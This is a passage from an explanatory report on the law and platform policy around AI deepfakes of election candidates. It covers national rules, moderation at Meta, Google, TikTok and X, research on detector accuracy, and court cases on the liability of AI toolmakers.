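In Taiwan, where defamation is a crime, prosecutors have used ordinary defamation law. A man in his sixties posted an AI-made photograph on Facebook showing a candidate for mayor of Taipei with a naked woman and drugs. 서울신문's *시장 후보가 나체 여성과 마약을?”…‘가짜 사진’ 퍼뜨린 60대男, 결국 [월드픽]* (2026) reported in October that prosecutors had suspended the charge for two years and ordered him to attend ten sessions of legal education. The candidate had agreed to accept redress. This looks like a sensible result for a private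 citizen, and it required no deepfake statute.

Taiwan also has a quicker remedy for candidates. They can ask the police to examine a suspicious recording and, if the police find it is fake, ask a platform or broadcaster to act within two days. This resembles Arizona's court declaration, except that a forensic laboratory makes the finding and the platform has to respond.

### Fast removal in India

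India relies more on fast removal than on punishment. Since February 2026, national rules for online services have required platforms to remove unlawful material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36 hours. The rules also require clear labels on realistic AI-made content. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection against liability for users' posts, which threatens a large company much more than a fine would.

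The Election Commission of India issues its own orders to parties and candidates. Since May 2024, it has expected parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. Before the Bihar state election in late 2025, it also required labels covering at least 10% of the visible area of AI-made images and videos, and told parties not to use anyone's likeness deceptively without consent. These orders bind political parties more than the public, and the commission relies largely on warnings and public censure to enforce them.

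Indian courts have also intervened. In September 2025, the Congress party's branch in Bihar posted an AI video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolds him for his politics. Within days, the Patna High Court ordered its removal. Modi was not a candidate in that election, and many viewers must have understood that the video was fake. The order shows how easily fast removal can extend to political criticism, and the rules have no general exemption for satire.

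Indian courts do not always side with the government. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that had set up an official unit to identify false information about the government. Abbas and colleagues cite the decision as one of several defeats for official bodies that judge what is true.

### The national rules side by side

| Place | Who is bound | Main penalty | Parody | Known enforcement over AI fakes |
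|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Everyone, for 90 days | Seven years in prison, or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won | No exception | Thousands of deletion requests; a few complaints and fines; a conviction under a related rule |
| Singapore | Everyone who publishes online election advertising | S$1,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | No separate exception, but the fake must be realistic | No prosecution publicly known |
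| Brazil | Campaigns, the public and platforms | Loss of candidacy or office | No express exception; some constitutional protection | Removal orders in 2024 |
| European Union | Providers and professional users of AI | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Lighter disclosure; personal use exempt | No fine publicly known |
| Denmark (proposal) | Anyone who shares the imitation | Removal and compensation | Exempt, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | None |
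| Canada | Everyone | Five years in prison and a C$50,000 fine | Exempt under the rule on misleading publications | None widely known |
| India | Platforms, parties and candidates | Loss of legal protection for platforms; censure for parties | No general exception | Court order against a party's video in 2025 |

### What these systems can do that American ones cannot

In Singapore, an official can order a fake removed from the internet during the campaign without involving a judge. This is the largest practical difference from American law, which treats most such orders as prior restraints. Such an order would help in case B but not in case A, where the phone calls can't be taken back.

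South Korea and Brazil can also ban fakes that are labelled, truthful or approved by the person shown. An American court would almost certainly reject such a ban under strict scrutiny. A ban this broad is simple to apply, since an official need not decide whether a label was big enough or whether the fake hurt a candidate. It also avoids the bias that worried American judges, because it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones.

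Other parts of these systems would be more familiar to American courts. The United States could punish a scheme like Sona's, and several states have tried to, using voter suppression laws. A disclosure rule modelled on the EU's might fare better in court than Montana's because it treats satire more gently, though Ninth Circuit precedent would still expose it to strict scrutiny.

The broad bans mainly burden people who deceived nobody. Open Net gives the example of a re-creation of a real event that left no footage, which is a crime in South Korea if someone makes it with AI to campaign. The same applies to a realistic avatar that hides the identity of a voter who fears retaliation. Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reports that the commission has told internet companies that content breaks the law if there is any possibility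 of misunderstanding. Under that standard, a company has little reason to keep a doubtful post online. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask the commission why it interferes with posts made out of fan support.

Open Net also objects that the ban was unnecessary, because the commission had already said that deepfakes containing false claims could be punished under the older offence of publishing falsehoods. The Ulsan conviction partly supports this, since that case centred on a false statement. But the ban also covers fakes whose content a prosecutor could not show to be false, including much of the satire.

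Schuldt's more general criticism is that earlier laws against false information in the region usually required some likely harm to the public, and the deepfake bans dropped that requirement. He expects this simpler kind of offence to appeal to governments in other areas too, because prosecutors can skip the hardest part of the case, proving likely harm. Some evidence supports his worry. Of the 409 measures that Abbas and colleagues collected, 59% allow imprisonment and only 26% allow an official to require a correction, which restricts speech far less. Countries with lower scores for political freedom also tend to have harsher powers, although the link is modest (a correlation of −0.35) and does not show that one causes the other.

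South Korea's Constitutional Court may narrow the country's ban. Open Net challenged Article 82-8 there in October 2025, and no ruling is publicly known. In an earlier case about election speech, the court wrote that for political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception".

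## What do social media and video platforms do about faked candidates?

Platforms can ban fakes of candidates even when the fakes are labeled, which American states mostly cannot do, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies. California tried to force large platforms to act against such fakes, but a federal judge blocked that attempt for X and Rumble. Among the biggest services, TikTok forbids most realistic fakes of politicians, Meta and Google rely mainly on labels, and X forbids deceptive fakes but promises little about enforcement.

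### The rules at Meta, Google, TikTok and X

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes false information likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, as Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* explains. It also prohibits false information about when, where and how to vote. Most other fakes can stay up, but Meta (2026) requires people to declare realistic video or audio they have digitally created or altered, and adds an "AI info" label to content it detects itself.

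Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* also requires political advertisers to disclose realistic material that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, if they made or edited it with another company's generative AI tools. Meta rejects ads that break this rule. An earlier version covered anything "digitally created or altered", so a campaign that splices a rival's speeches together by hand no longer has to disclose the edit.

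Since June 2026 Meta has also scanned political ads for AI content. When it finds some, Meta puts the label in the "About this ad" panel, which viewers open from a three-dot menu. Pavón (2025) explained in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* that advertisers and experts wanted one central place for information about an ad. But few voters are likely to open a menu to check whether a candidate's confession is real.

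Meta blocks new political ads in the last week of an American campaign because there may be too little time to contest new claims. California and Hawaii made a similar argument in court about timing and lost. Ads that have already appeared at least once can continue, so the campaign in case B, which launches its invented confession to bribery three weeks before the vote, could keep running it until election day.

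Google's *Political content* requires election advertisers to tick a box if an ad contains synthetic or altered material that gives a false picture of real people or events. Google then adds a label to video ads that play within other videos and to some mobile ads. In other formats, the advertiser must add a prominent notice. The American rule covers ads about candidates for federal, state and territorial office, so an ad that fakes a mayoral candidate could fall outside it. Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account for breaking the disclosure rule. A campaign that first breaks the rule in the final week would keep its account until the vote, although Google could still reject the ad.

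YouTube, which Google owns, requires creators to disclose AI content in ordinary videos too. Richardson (2026) wrote in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the site had recently begun to add some AI labels automatically.

TikTok bans paid political advertising, including posts that creators are paid to make. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) contains its community guidelines, which require labels on realistic AI content and forbid fakes that mislead people about matters of public importance, even if they are labeled. The forbidden examples include a political endorsement that never happened and a public figure falsely linked to crime. The ad in case B would break two rules. Spoofs and memes are allowed. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* (2025) also bars advertisers from using public figures in false endorsements.

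X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits fabricated media of a real person if the poster presents it as authentic and it could cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues. It does not generally require AI content to be labeled. X can limit a post's reach, require its deletion or suspend the account, but says it "may not take action" when it cannot reliably tell whether media is misleading. X also has a public-interest exception, which it explains mainly in terms of world leaders. The exception lets some rule-breaking posts stay up behind a notice, which could help an officeholder who posts a fake of an opponent.

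Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the older version of X's rule, expressly provided for labels on misleading posts. X's current page does not list labels among its penalties. In January 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted a new warning for edited visuals, but few details were available, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). In March X set a firmer penalty, though not for election content. Creators who post undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026).

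| | Meta | Google and YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake in an ordinary post | Usually allowed; the user must declare video and audio | The creator must disclose AI content | Banned if it misleads on a matter of public importance | Banned if deceptive and potentially harmful |
| Political ads in the US | Allowed with AI disclosure; no new ads in the final week | Allowed with AI disclosure, except in some states | Banned | Allowed |
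| Case B, the labelled confession | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Banned | Unclear, because the ad has a label |
| Special help for candidates | Removal of impostor accounts; face recognition against scam ads | Face matching on YouTube | None beyond ordinary reports | Reports of impostor accounts |

The case C video, a captioned parody about parking tickets, should be allowed on all of these services, though some may require an AI label.

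### YouTube's tool for finding a candidate's face

In March 2026 YouTube opened its likeness-detection tool to a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates. Participants enrol with a selfie video and government identification, and approval can take up to five days, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Government Officials, Journalists, and Political Candidates*. The software then scans new uploads for AI-generated versions of each participant's face and lists the matches on a private page, where the participant can request removal.

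YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that "detection does not guarantee removal". Staff judge each removal request under the site's privacy guidelines and may leave parody or satire up. The detection tool looks mainly for faces, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), so it could miss a cloned voice played over pictures of a polling station. A candidate who waits for a fake to appear before enrolling could lose most of the last week of the campaign.

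Meta uses face recognition more narrowly, to find ads that exploit public figures' images for fraud. It may therefore run a face check on a fake video of a senator promoting an investment scheme, but not on one of a senator confessing to bribery. Meta also removes accounts that pose as someone else, but neither Dan Patrick nor Derrick Van Orden needed a false account to post AI videos of an opponent.

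### How a platform handles a fake

Platforms usually start by asking uploaders to declare AI-generated content, which works only if the uploader is honest or fears a penalty. In the University of Washington study of campaign content, none of the 505 X posts researchers checked had an AI label, although some of the images were probably genuine.

Platforms can also read provenance data, which records where a file came from. Meta and TikTok use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An AI tool writes a record into the file's metadata, and the platform turns it into a label. Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to the output of its own tools. These methods fail when the tool adds no mark or somebody removes it. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was also concerned by reports that Meta properly labels only a portion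 of what its own AI tools produce.

Automated systems then look for suspicious content. TikTok screens uploads before they appear, removes clear violations and sends doubtful ones to human moderators. In 2024, more than 96% of the content that its automated systems removed came down before anyone viewed it. That percentage is a poor guide to how well the company catches faked candidates, because TikTok reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity, and misinformation often needs specialist moderators or fact-checkers. Researchers also cannot use TikTok's filing to count the political deepfakes it removed, because the filing omits information by category of content. TikTok left that information out because a court held, in a lawsuit brought by X, that California could not require it.

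If the software misses a fake, the platform depends on people to report it. A reviewer must then decide whether the video is fake, whether it is satire and whether it breaks a rule before the platform labels it, reduces its reach or removes it. TikTok can keep doubtful content out of its main recommendation feed while it investigates, which limits the damage.

### Why detectors struggle with political video

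*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested published detectors on 10,800 AI-generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 genuine clips of speeches, protests, briefings and legislatures. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.448 to 0.781. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers had set the detectors to flag 5% of genuine footage as fake, but they flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of genuine political clips. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 political clips, of which 20 are fake. At the 10.6% rate, the detector would flag about 104 genuine clips. Even if it also caught every fake, more than four out of five flagged clips would be genuine, so a platform that removed every flagged clip would mostly remove genuine political speech.

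Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested whether fakes could be altered to evade detectors. Changing each pixel by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a viewer to notice, hid nearly every fake from detectors not designed to resist attacks. Changes this small could also make four detectors flag nearly every genuine clip as fake. A campaign could use this method to get a rival's damaging but authentic recording flagged as fake.

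Their own detector, Tau-Anchor, did much better, scoring 0.941. After changes of up to two steps per pixel, it still flagged 66.8% of the fakes, compared with at most 28.9% for the published detectors. Its false alarm rate on genuine clips rose from 8% to 14% when the researchers attacked those clips in the same way.

These results do not directly measure the systems that Meta or TikTok use, which are private. An attacker would also know less about a platform's detector than the researchers knew about theirs, and compression during upload might undo some tiny changes. However, the clips came from freely available generators, a realistic choice for someone who wants to avoid the watermarks and restrictions of commercial services.

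### The Oversight Board's cases against Meta

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. In February 2024, the Board let Meta leave up an edited video that made Joe Biden appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. According to AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024), the Board held that the video fell outside Meta's rule on manipulated media but urged the company to label such media. Meta expanded its AI labeling that April, and in July it stopped removing videos solely because they had been manipulated.

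Later cases show that flagged videos may not get a review or a stronger label. A misleading protest video in the Philippines drew about 100,000 views, and Meta's systems queued it for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. An AI video that claimed to show war damage in the Israeli city of Haifa drew more than 700,000 views. Users reported it, but Meta neither removed it nor added its stronger "High Risk" label, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*. Meta's Oversight Board would have left both videos up with that label. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board asked Meta for separate rules on AI content.

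The closest case to a faked candidate involved a Labour councillor in Scotland. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an AI video in which she appeared to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. The album containing the video drew more than 5,000 views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). Meta left the video up without an AI label. It explained in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* that the video seemed intended as comedy and was unlikely to create a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public.

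The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the post on 17 September 2026, ten months after it appeared. But the Board based its order on hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). The video in case B, an invented confession to taking bribes, insults no protected group, so the ruling would not require Meta to remove it. The Board made nine recommendations, according to Constantin (*Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). Bell (*Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, 2026) reported that the Board wants Meta to prioritize AI content when users report it.

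Meta used the same words to explain why it left up an eight-second AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. Hundreds of users had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*. No ruling in the case is publicly known. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organizations, argued that Meta should label a fake whenever it carries a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. Under that standard, Meta would probably have labeled the councillor's video. It would also label more satire, although a small label interferes with a joke much less than removal does.

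### What became of the 2024 accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. They included Google, Meta, TikTok and X, as well as ElevenLabs, whose software had cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire calls less than a month earlier. The signatories promised to develop detection and provenance tools, look for deceptive election content on their services and respond to it appropriately. They did not promise to ban it, and the accord had no independent enforcement.

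Few platform rules can be traced to the accord. Google's disclosure rule for synthetic election ads dates from November 2023 and Meta's from January 2024, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*. Google, Meta and TikTok have continued to work on provenance and labels, but they might have done so without the accord. Deceptive AI did not overwhelm the 2024 elections, but this is only weak evidence that the accord succeeded, because campaigns spent very little on identifiable AI ads that year.

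The accord covered only the 2024 elections, and no replacement is publicly known. Meta and Google don't mention the accord in their main statements on the 2026 midterms, even though AI attack ads were far more common by then.

### Can voters rely on voluntary rules?

Voluntary rules have advantages over laws. A platform can act within minutes and apply one policy in every state, and if it makes a mistake, the user loses a post instead of getting a criminal record. TikTok's ban on labelled fakes would probably fail strict scrutiny if a state enacted it. Platforms can also set different rules, so someone who thinks TikTok removes too much satire can post it on X.

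Legal duties can also backfire. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU in response to its political advertising regulation. Google also refuses state and local election ads in Washington and Maryland, and has done so since both states tightened their disclosure rules for online ads. These restrictions keep out paid fakes, but they also deprive honest candidates of a cheap way to reach voters.

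The main objection is that a company can weaken its rules whenever its owners or the political climate change. Pitt Cyber's timeline records that Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, that the company lifted its ban on political ads within months, and that it cut half its election integrity team in 2023. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program. Its replacement, Community Notes, publishes a correction only when contributors who usually disagree with each other support it. That protects against partisan corrections, but contributors may agree too slowly when a fake depicts one side's candidate.

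When Musk reposted the Kamala Harris parody without its disclaimer, X's staff would have had to enforce the company's rule against its owner.

TikTok rewrote its US terms when its American business changed hands in January 2026 (Duong and Naidu, 2026, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*). But its April filing reported no change to the community guidelines, and ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* recorded the ban on misleading AI content in their version dated 24 September. The new owners could still drop the ban at any time. YouTube supports the proposed NO FAKES Act, which would create protections that platforms could not repeal.

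## When is the maker or seller of an AI tool liable today?

A company that trains or sells a general-purpose AI tool is rarely liable when a user fakes a candidate's voice or image with it. Most election deepfake laws apply to whoever publishes the deepfake, and a company is usually liable for a customer's wrongdoing only if it meant to help. The risk is greater if the company's own software supplied the unlawful part of the content, if it built or advertised the tool for faking real people, or if a statute regulates the tool directly. No American court is publicly known to have held a toolmaker liable for a deepfake of a candidate, so the most relevant rulings come from suits by voice actors, scammed investors and people defamed by a chatbot.

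### Why election deepfake laws stop at the publisher

Minnesota's election ban applies to anyone who "disseminates a deep fake" or agrees to do so, according to the text quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). A company that generates a video and returns it privately to the customer has not disseminated it in the ordinary sense of the word. The Texas offence would not apply to the company either unless it also published the video.

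These laws also require an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election's result. AI companies sell subscriptions to all sides, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company wanted a particular candidate to lose.

Colorado and Arizona explicitly exempt toolmakers. In case B, the attack ad with the invented bribe confession, the company that sold the video generator would not be liable in either state.

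Liability is less clear when the company running an AI tool also publishes its output. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered some users' requests by posting edited pictures of real people in public replies on X. A candidate could argue that xAI itself had spread those images. Proving intent would probably still be difficult, since the judge in X's suit against Minnesota found X indifferent to its users' motives.

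### Does Section 230 cover what a model generates?

Section 230 protects online services from liability only for content that others supplied, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider. A company that helped develop a statement therefore can't rely on Section 230 for that statement.

The leading test comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The court held that a service develops content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost its protection for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, but kept it for what users wrote in an open comment box.

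Many lawyers think generated content fails this test. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT's own output is challenged, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer agree in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

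Companies mainly reply that a chatbot only remixes text other people wrote, or that the user's prompt determines the result. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* predicts that the first argument will fail if the plaintiff can show that the false claim had not appeared anywhere before. On the second, American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* points out that the output depends on the training data, the model's design and the prompt, which makes it hard to name a single creator.

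The argument about prompts is stronger for impersonation than for chatbot errors, because the user asks for the falsehood. In case A, the robocall giving the wrong voting day, the consultant typed every word. The voice-cloning company could argue that it added nothing to the lie if voters sued over the false date, but its software did produce the cloned voice that the candidate might sue over. Case B depends on how much the user specified. A campaign that uploads a full script has created more of the confession than one that types "make him admit to taking a bribe" and lets the model write the words and stage the hidden-camera scene.

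The closest ruling so far, in Bouck v. Meta, concerns advertisements. Investors said they had lost money in a share-price scam advertised on Facebook, and that Meta's generative AI tools had written some of the ads' text and made some of their images. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 in March 2026. He reasoned that the scammers had inspired the wording, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a similar suit, Suddeth v. Meta, because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads that the scammers created.

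Bouck would help a candidate who sued a deployer, since the campaign in case B also supplies an idea that software turns into a persuasive ad. Its authority is limited because Seeborg is a trial judge and had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. Although the investors had defeated the Section 230 defence, he dismissed the case in June on other grounds. If Meta had made the false statements itself, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars most securities-fraud class actions under state law.

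Crowell's survey of the case law, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), concluded in August that the question was still open, and no appeals court is publicly known to have settled it. The trend favours plaintiffs at the early stages, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). The Ninth Circuit held in August that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, argues that this ruling destroys the section's main benefit of ending weak cases before they become expensive.

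### Suits over cloned voices and generated images

The most detailed ruling on voice cloning is Judge J. Paul Oetken's 2025 decision in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. The buyers promised to use Lehrman's recordings only for academic research and Sage's only for internal test scripts. According to the complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company. The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

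Oetken let several claims proceed:

- Breach of contract, because the buyers had agreed to limits on how they would use the recordings.
- New York's consumer protection law.
- New York's statute against using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law excluded clones of living people, because a later amendment mentioned digital replicas only of the dead. Oetken rejected this, reasoning that the older text already covered any recognizable likeness.

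The judge dismissed most of the federal trademark claims and the copyright claims over the cloned voices. Copyright protects a particular recording, and an imitation of the speaker saying different words does not copy it. He let the actors try again on their claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings.

A candidate would have a harder case than the actors did. Lovo chose the actors, cloned their voices, named the clones and used them in its own marketing. In case A, the consultant uploaded the clip, and the service may never have learned whose voice it was. The New York statute also does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, and campaign speech is usually one or the other. The candidate could reply that charging money to clone a voice is a use in trade, whatever the customer does with the clone afterwards. Oetken did not have to decide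 that question.

The actors may never get a final ruling. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, listing assets of $245,224, and Oetken paused the suit in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

Suits over images mostly target xAI. In one proposed class action, a woman says Grok made a sexualized picture of her for an X user. Her claims include defective design, negligence, defamation and violation of California's right of publicity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March 2026 over sexual images of them as minors. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes their case as a possible test of Section 230. xAI has asked a judge to halt a proposed class action in San José while it seeks to move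 the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. No ruling on the merits of these claims is publicly known.

The design claims matter most for toolmakers because they allege that the model is a product its maker should have built with better safeguards, so it matters less who published the image. But product liability has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, while a candidate's main losses are reputation and votes.

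### Defamation suits over AI output

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over false statements by its chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that he had not shown that anyone else saw or believed the statements, or that it had acted with actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents and left the novel questions for later. She also let Starbuck pursue his theory that Google had deliberately built bias against him into the model, although he learned of the alleged bias from the chatbot.

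In the best-known earlier case, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters also could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that the claim had harmed him.

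In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich treated Google as directly responsible for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries, which had associated two publishers with scams by confusing them with other companies. Techdirt's *Liability stories* reports that the court granted a temporary injunction because the summaries were Google's own content and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

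These cases are a poor match for a faked candidate because chatbot errors mislead the person who asked. The campaign in case B knows the confession is invented, so the company deceives nobody by delivering the video. The video misleads voters only after the campaign publishes it. An American court would also ask what the company itself knew. If an automated system fulfils thousands of requests an hour, a candidate would have little evidence that anyone at the company knew the confession was false, unless staff reviewed the request or the candidate had already complained.

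### When a company answers for its customers

Secondary liability makes one person responsible for helping with another's wrong, so it requires an underlying wrong. The actors' secondary copyright claim against Lovo failed because they had not shown that any customer copied their original recordings.

The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after being told they were pirating songs. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

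The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent in two ways: by showing either that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service for that purpose, or that it tailored the service to infringement, leaving it with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had closed off other forms of secondary liability.

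Under the same reasoning, the voice-cloning service in case A would probably not be liable. Audiobook producers and people who have lost their voices use such services lawfully, and knowing in general that some customers clone politicians' voices would not prove intent. A company that advertised with the slogan "make your opponent say anything" would be far more likely to be liable. The developer of an open-weight model is even further removed from the fake than a cloning service, because the user's own computer produces it.

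*Cox* is a copyright decision, and state courts need not follow it when they apply state fraud or impersonation law. Many of them hold a person liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. Under that test, it matters whether an AI company knew about the particular request. ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall, had the script in its system, but no proceeding tested whether that amounted to knowledge.

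A similar question arose in Bouck, where Meta said that only software had reviewed the fraudulent ads. Judge Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then plead ignorance. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog reported the ruling, thought the judge had dealt too briefly with the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

Federal regulators have also tried to hold toolmakers responsible, then retreated. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive people through a feature that produced detailed fake reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature, but the agency cancelled the order in December 2025 under new leadership. The FTC also proposed a rule in February 2024 to ban companies from supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, will be used for unlawful impersonation.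 It is not known to have adopted that rule.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's 2026 law on AI-generated nudity bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original did not show. A company can break the law even if the user never publishes the image. Civil penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

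xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It called the statute an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", CBS News reported. The company said the law could cover pictures of shirtless men and harmless images of people in swimwear. It also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images would owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*.

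In its *Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI has no free-speech interest of its own, because users are the speakers and the company only supplies a tool. Of the state's arguments, this one matters most for other toolmakers. The state also argues that the law regulates conduct, namely whether a product may have a certain feature, and that much of the material covered, such as child sexual abuse images and obscenity, has no constitutional protection. It says the law doesn't restrict parody, because it covers only images that a reasonable person would believe. The law exempts services that require technical skill from the user, such as ordinary photo-editing software.

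Whether a toolmaker is a speaker is disputed. xAI relied on a 1983 Supreme Court decision that struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The decision suggests that government cannot restrict speech by burdening its tools. Minnesota replied that the newspaper in that case was itself a speaker. In 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, gave Minnesota's position some support in a suit over a teenager's suicide. Futurism reported that she was not yet persuaded that words assembled by a language model are speech. Her ruling came early in the case and concerned chatbot conversations, not images that a user had designed.

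Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that the company had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He left the constitutional issues, which he called complex, for later (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026).

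The Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. The judges may have thought the law was probably unconstitutional or disagreed with Frank about delay and harm. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's election ban because Mary Franson had waited sixteen months to ask. xAI waited less than three months. No decision on the appeal is publicly known.

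The law had already changed Grok in Minnesota by the time Frank paused it, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). This is clearer evidence of changed behaviour than exists so far for any election deepfake law, though it concerns one company facing very large penalties.

A similar ban on tools that fake candidates would be harder to defend. Political satire and criticism have the strongest constitutional protection, and few political fakes fall into an unprotected category, as child sexual abuse images do. The ban would also be harder to implement, because software can check whether an edit adds nudity to a photograph but cannot determine from a script whether a candidate said the words or agreed to the video.

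### Marking duties and tools built for impersonation

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, regulates tools without forbidding any content. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly available in the state. For images, video and audio, the company must do the following:

- embed a hidden disclosure that gives its name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is technically feasible;
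- offer users the option of adding a visible label;
- provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made a file;
- require businesses that license the system to keep the disclosure feature working, and cut off those that remove it.

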